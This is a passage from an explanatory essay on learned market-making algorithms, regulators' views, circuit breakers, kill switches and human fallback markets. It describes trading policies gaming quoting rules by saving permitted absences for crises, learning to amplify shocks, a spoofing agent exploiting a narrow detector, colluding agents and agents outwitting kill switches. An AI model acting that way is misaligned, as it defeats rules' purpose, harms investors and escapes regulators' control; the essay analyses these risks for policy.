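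The obligation also lapses in exceptional circumstances, including war, disorderly trading, technical failures that prevent the firm from managing its risk, and extreme volatility that triggers the exchange's own safety mechanisms for most securities in a market segment. A crash in a single share would not normally qualify, so a learned policy that stops quoting whenever its volatility input is high could break the agreement. The designer should therefore give the policy information about the firm's obligations, such as how many hours the firm has already quoted that day. With this information, the policy could also learn to save its permitted absences for the worst moments, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. Exchanges must therefore also offer incentives for quoting in stressed conditions.

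These details come from the rules as first adopted, and later amendments may have changed some of them. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 apply to one firm at a time. RTS 6 requires that an algorithm not contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm can test only its own programs, not those its rivals are about to use. RTS 8 comes closer to addressing the combined effect of many firms' algorithms because it is meant to keep many market makers present at once. Trading halts address that effect directly. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, whatever the cause.

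British regulators have so far kept to rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Breeden (2026) defends this approach as flexible and rejects the committee's charge that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happens. More general guidance has followed. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set out 12 sound practices for using AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms that use AI agents.

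### Would learned policies all do the same thing?

Central banks worry most about what happens when many programs react alike. Suppose ten market makers each stop quoting in 10% of volatile hours. All ten will be absent in one volatile hour out of ten billion if they decide independently, but in one out of ten if they all respond to the same signal. Every firm would report 90% presence in both cases, so no one could distinguish the two cases by testing a single firm.

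Hall expects more correlation for economic reasons. Human traders differ partly because each can process only some of the available information, and those differences make the market more resilient. Once firms agree on the best kind of model and can feed it all readable data, they have little financial reason to pay for alternatives. Hall calls this an intuition and accepts that new models might increase diversity at first. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a theoretical model in which such herding is one of three effects that reinforce each other, and another is that predictions change the prices they are meant to predict.

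The economist Raghuram Rajan agrees that correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, but questions how likely it is. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three clearly different poems. He also cites Anand and colleagues (2026), who found that differences in the design and training of AI systems weaken coordination.

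The poems are weak evidence about markets. A chatbot can rewrite a verse in many good ways and loses nothing by choosing an unusual one. A market maker that holds too many shares in a falling market has far fewer good options, and most policies will lower their quotes, buy less or leave the market. Differently built policies can therefore move in the same direction for the same reason. Rajan's own example of the 1987 crash supports this. Many funds then used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, and their simple rules contributed to the crash without any AI.

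He also suggests, more hopefully, that AI might keep providing liquidity while people panic. A learned market maker could do this only if staying in the market earned it a higher reward than withdrawing.

Hall's second concern is that a trading algorithm could learn to predict what other traders will do, make its largest profits in turbulent markets, and so learn to amplify shocks. Nobody would see this tendency on ordinary days, so he suggests stress tests that search for it. He also suggests training algorithms to follow the regulators' rule book. Such training suits language models better than the market makers in most of the studies above, because those market makers can't read a rule book. Their designers would have to turn each rule into a penalty or a fixed limit, and Byrd's spoofing agent showed how much harm can remain when a penalty covers only the behaviour that a detector recognises.

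### What officials see in today's markets

Hall stressed in 2024 that he was describing a possible future, not markets as they were. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning publicly, and more specifically, that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

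Two weeks later, the FPC judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important parts of finance remains limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to increase with the authority firms give these systems, and notes that harm could arise even if every system does what its owner intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Hall's position is compatible with the committee's because he was warning about what could happen, while the committee was describing current use. However, the word "agent" is as ambiguous here as in the survey the Bank published in October.

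Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could then amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She also considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. That is certainly true of market making, where a program may change its quotes many times a second.

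The Bank of England, the German Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched an experiment in June 2026 to study such behaviour. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) places agents based on large language models in a simulated market and compares them with agents that follow fixed rules. The BIS plans to examine what makes their decisions similar, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

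The agents in Project Logos are portfolio managers, not market makers: they decide how much money to put into each asset. The experiment could show whether such investors would all sell at once, which would help anyone designing a market maker to survive the sale, but it won't show whether market makers would stay in the market. Its findings about how similar the agents are may not apply to market makers either, because language models learn from much the same public text, whereas a trading firm can train its market maker from scratch in a private simulator.

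### Stopping the whole market

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch before regulation arrives, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

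A halt is meant to give people time to find out what is wrong and buyers time to return. In the 2010 crash, prices began to recover after a five-second pause. A halt also stops chains of forced sales like the one above, because prices can't fall and push the next firm past its limit while nobody is trading.

A switch that stops only AI programs would be much harder to build than a general halt, because the exchange would have to know which orders come from learned policies, and the orders themselves don't show this. Rules could require firms to label them, but stopping the labelled programs might make a crash worse. Suppose bids for 1,000 shares are waiting near the current price, and learned market makers posted the bids for 600 of them. An investor can sell 500 shares near that price. If the switch removes the bids for 600, the same order uses up the remaining 400 and the last 100 shares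 have to sell at a lower price.

Traders who expect a market-wide halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which brings it closer. China introduced such a halt in January 2016 and suspended it after falling prices triggered it on two of the first four trading days. The regulator partly blamed this rush to sell. An agent trained in a simulator with halts could learn to sell early too. Stopping one market also leaves firms exposed in others. A market maker that owns shares and has sold futures against them is protected only while it can trade both.

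Adrian (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that circuit breakers and kill switches have helped to contain stress on exchanges, but may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where no single operator can stop all trading. He sees a potential risk to financial stability if the speed and automation of liquid markets spread to these less liquid ones. Dealers who quote directly to clients, like those in the studies of competing learners, often trade in these less liquid markets.

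### A market with a human fallback

Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, doubts that circuit breakers and kill switches would give people as much control as they expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole in August, he calls them partly an illusion. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents, an imbalance he calls asymmetric understanding. His slides put the phrase "kill switch illusion" beside the risk of becoming dependent on the technology. This suggests that authorities can't switch off programs that do most of the trading unless something else is ready to take over.

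Brunnermeier therefore proposes segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* describes this as a contingency option for the whole financial system, a market that works as it would have at least a decade ago. He also favours simple, blunt rules over finely tuned ones, since a clever agent can look for gaps in the details. He deliberately examines an extreme scenario, and thinks that the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

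A fallback market needs traders, money and regular practice, which it would struggle to get in calm times. Suppose half the spread is 1 cent in the automated market and 5 cents in the human one. Nearly every investor would choose the automated market, and the human market would be empty when a crisis came. A rule could require investors to send 5% of their orders to the human market, which would cost them an extra 0.2 cents a share on average. This small cost would protect investors only if the human dealers were willing to trade during a crisis. They would face the same falling prices and informed customers as the programs, and could withdraw for the same reasons.

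Markets a decade ago were already highly automated, as was the market that crashed in 2010. A fallback that truly relied on human traders would have to be modelled on an earlier period, when trading was slower and more expensive.

Rajan asks whether the future will really set humans against AI, or people with AI against other people with AI. In the second case, a market reserved for humans would be hard to define, let alone police. He would rather start with familiar tools, such as capital, collateral, supervision and limits on size and borrowing, and wait for more experience before changing policy. These tools work without anyone having to understand the program. If a market maker has to hold 20 dollars of its own money for every 100 dollars of shares, it can absorb a 20% fall whether a person, a formula or a learned policy chose its quotes. But capital only helps a firm survive its losses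 and doesn't oblige it to keep quoting, so market makers could still all withdraw at once.
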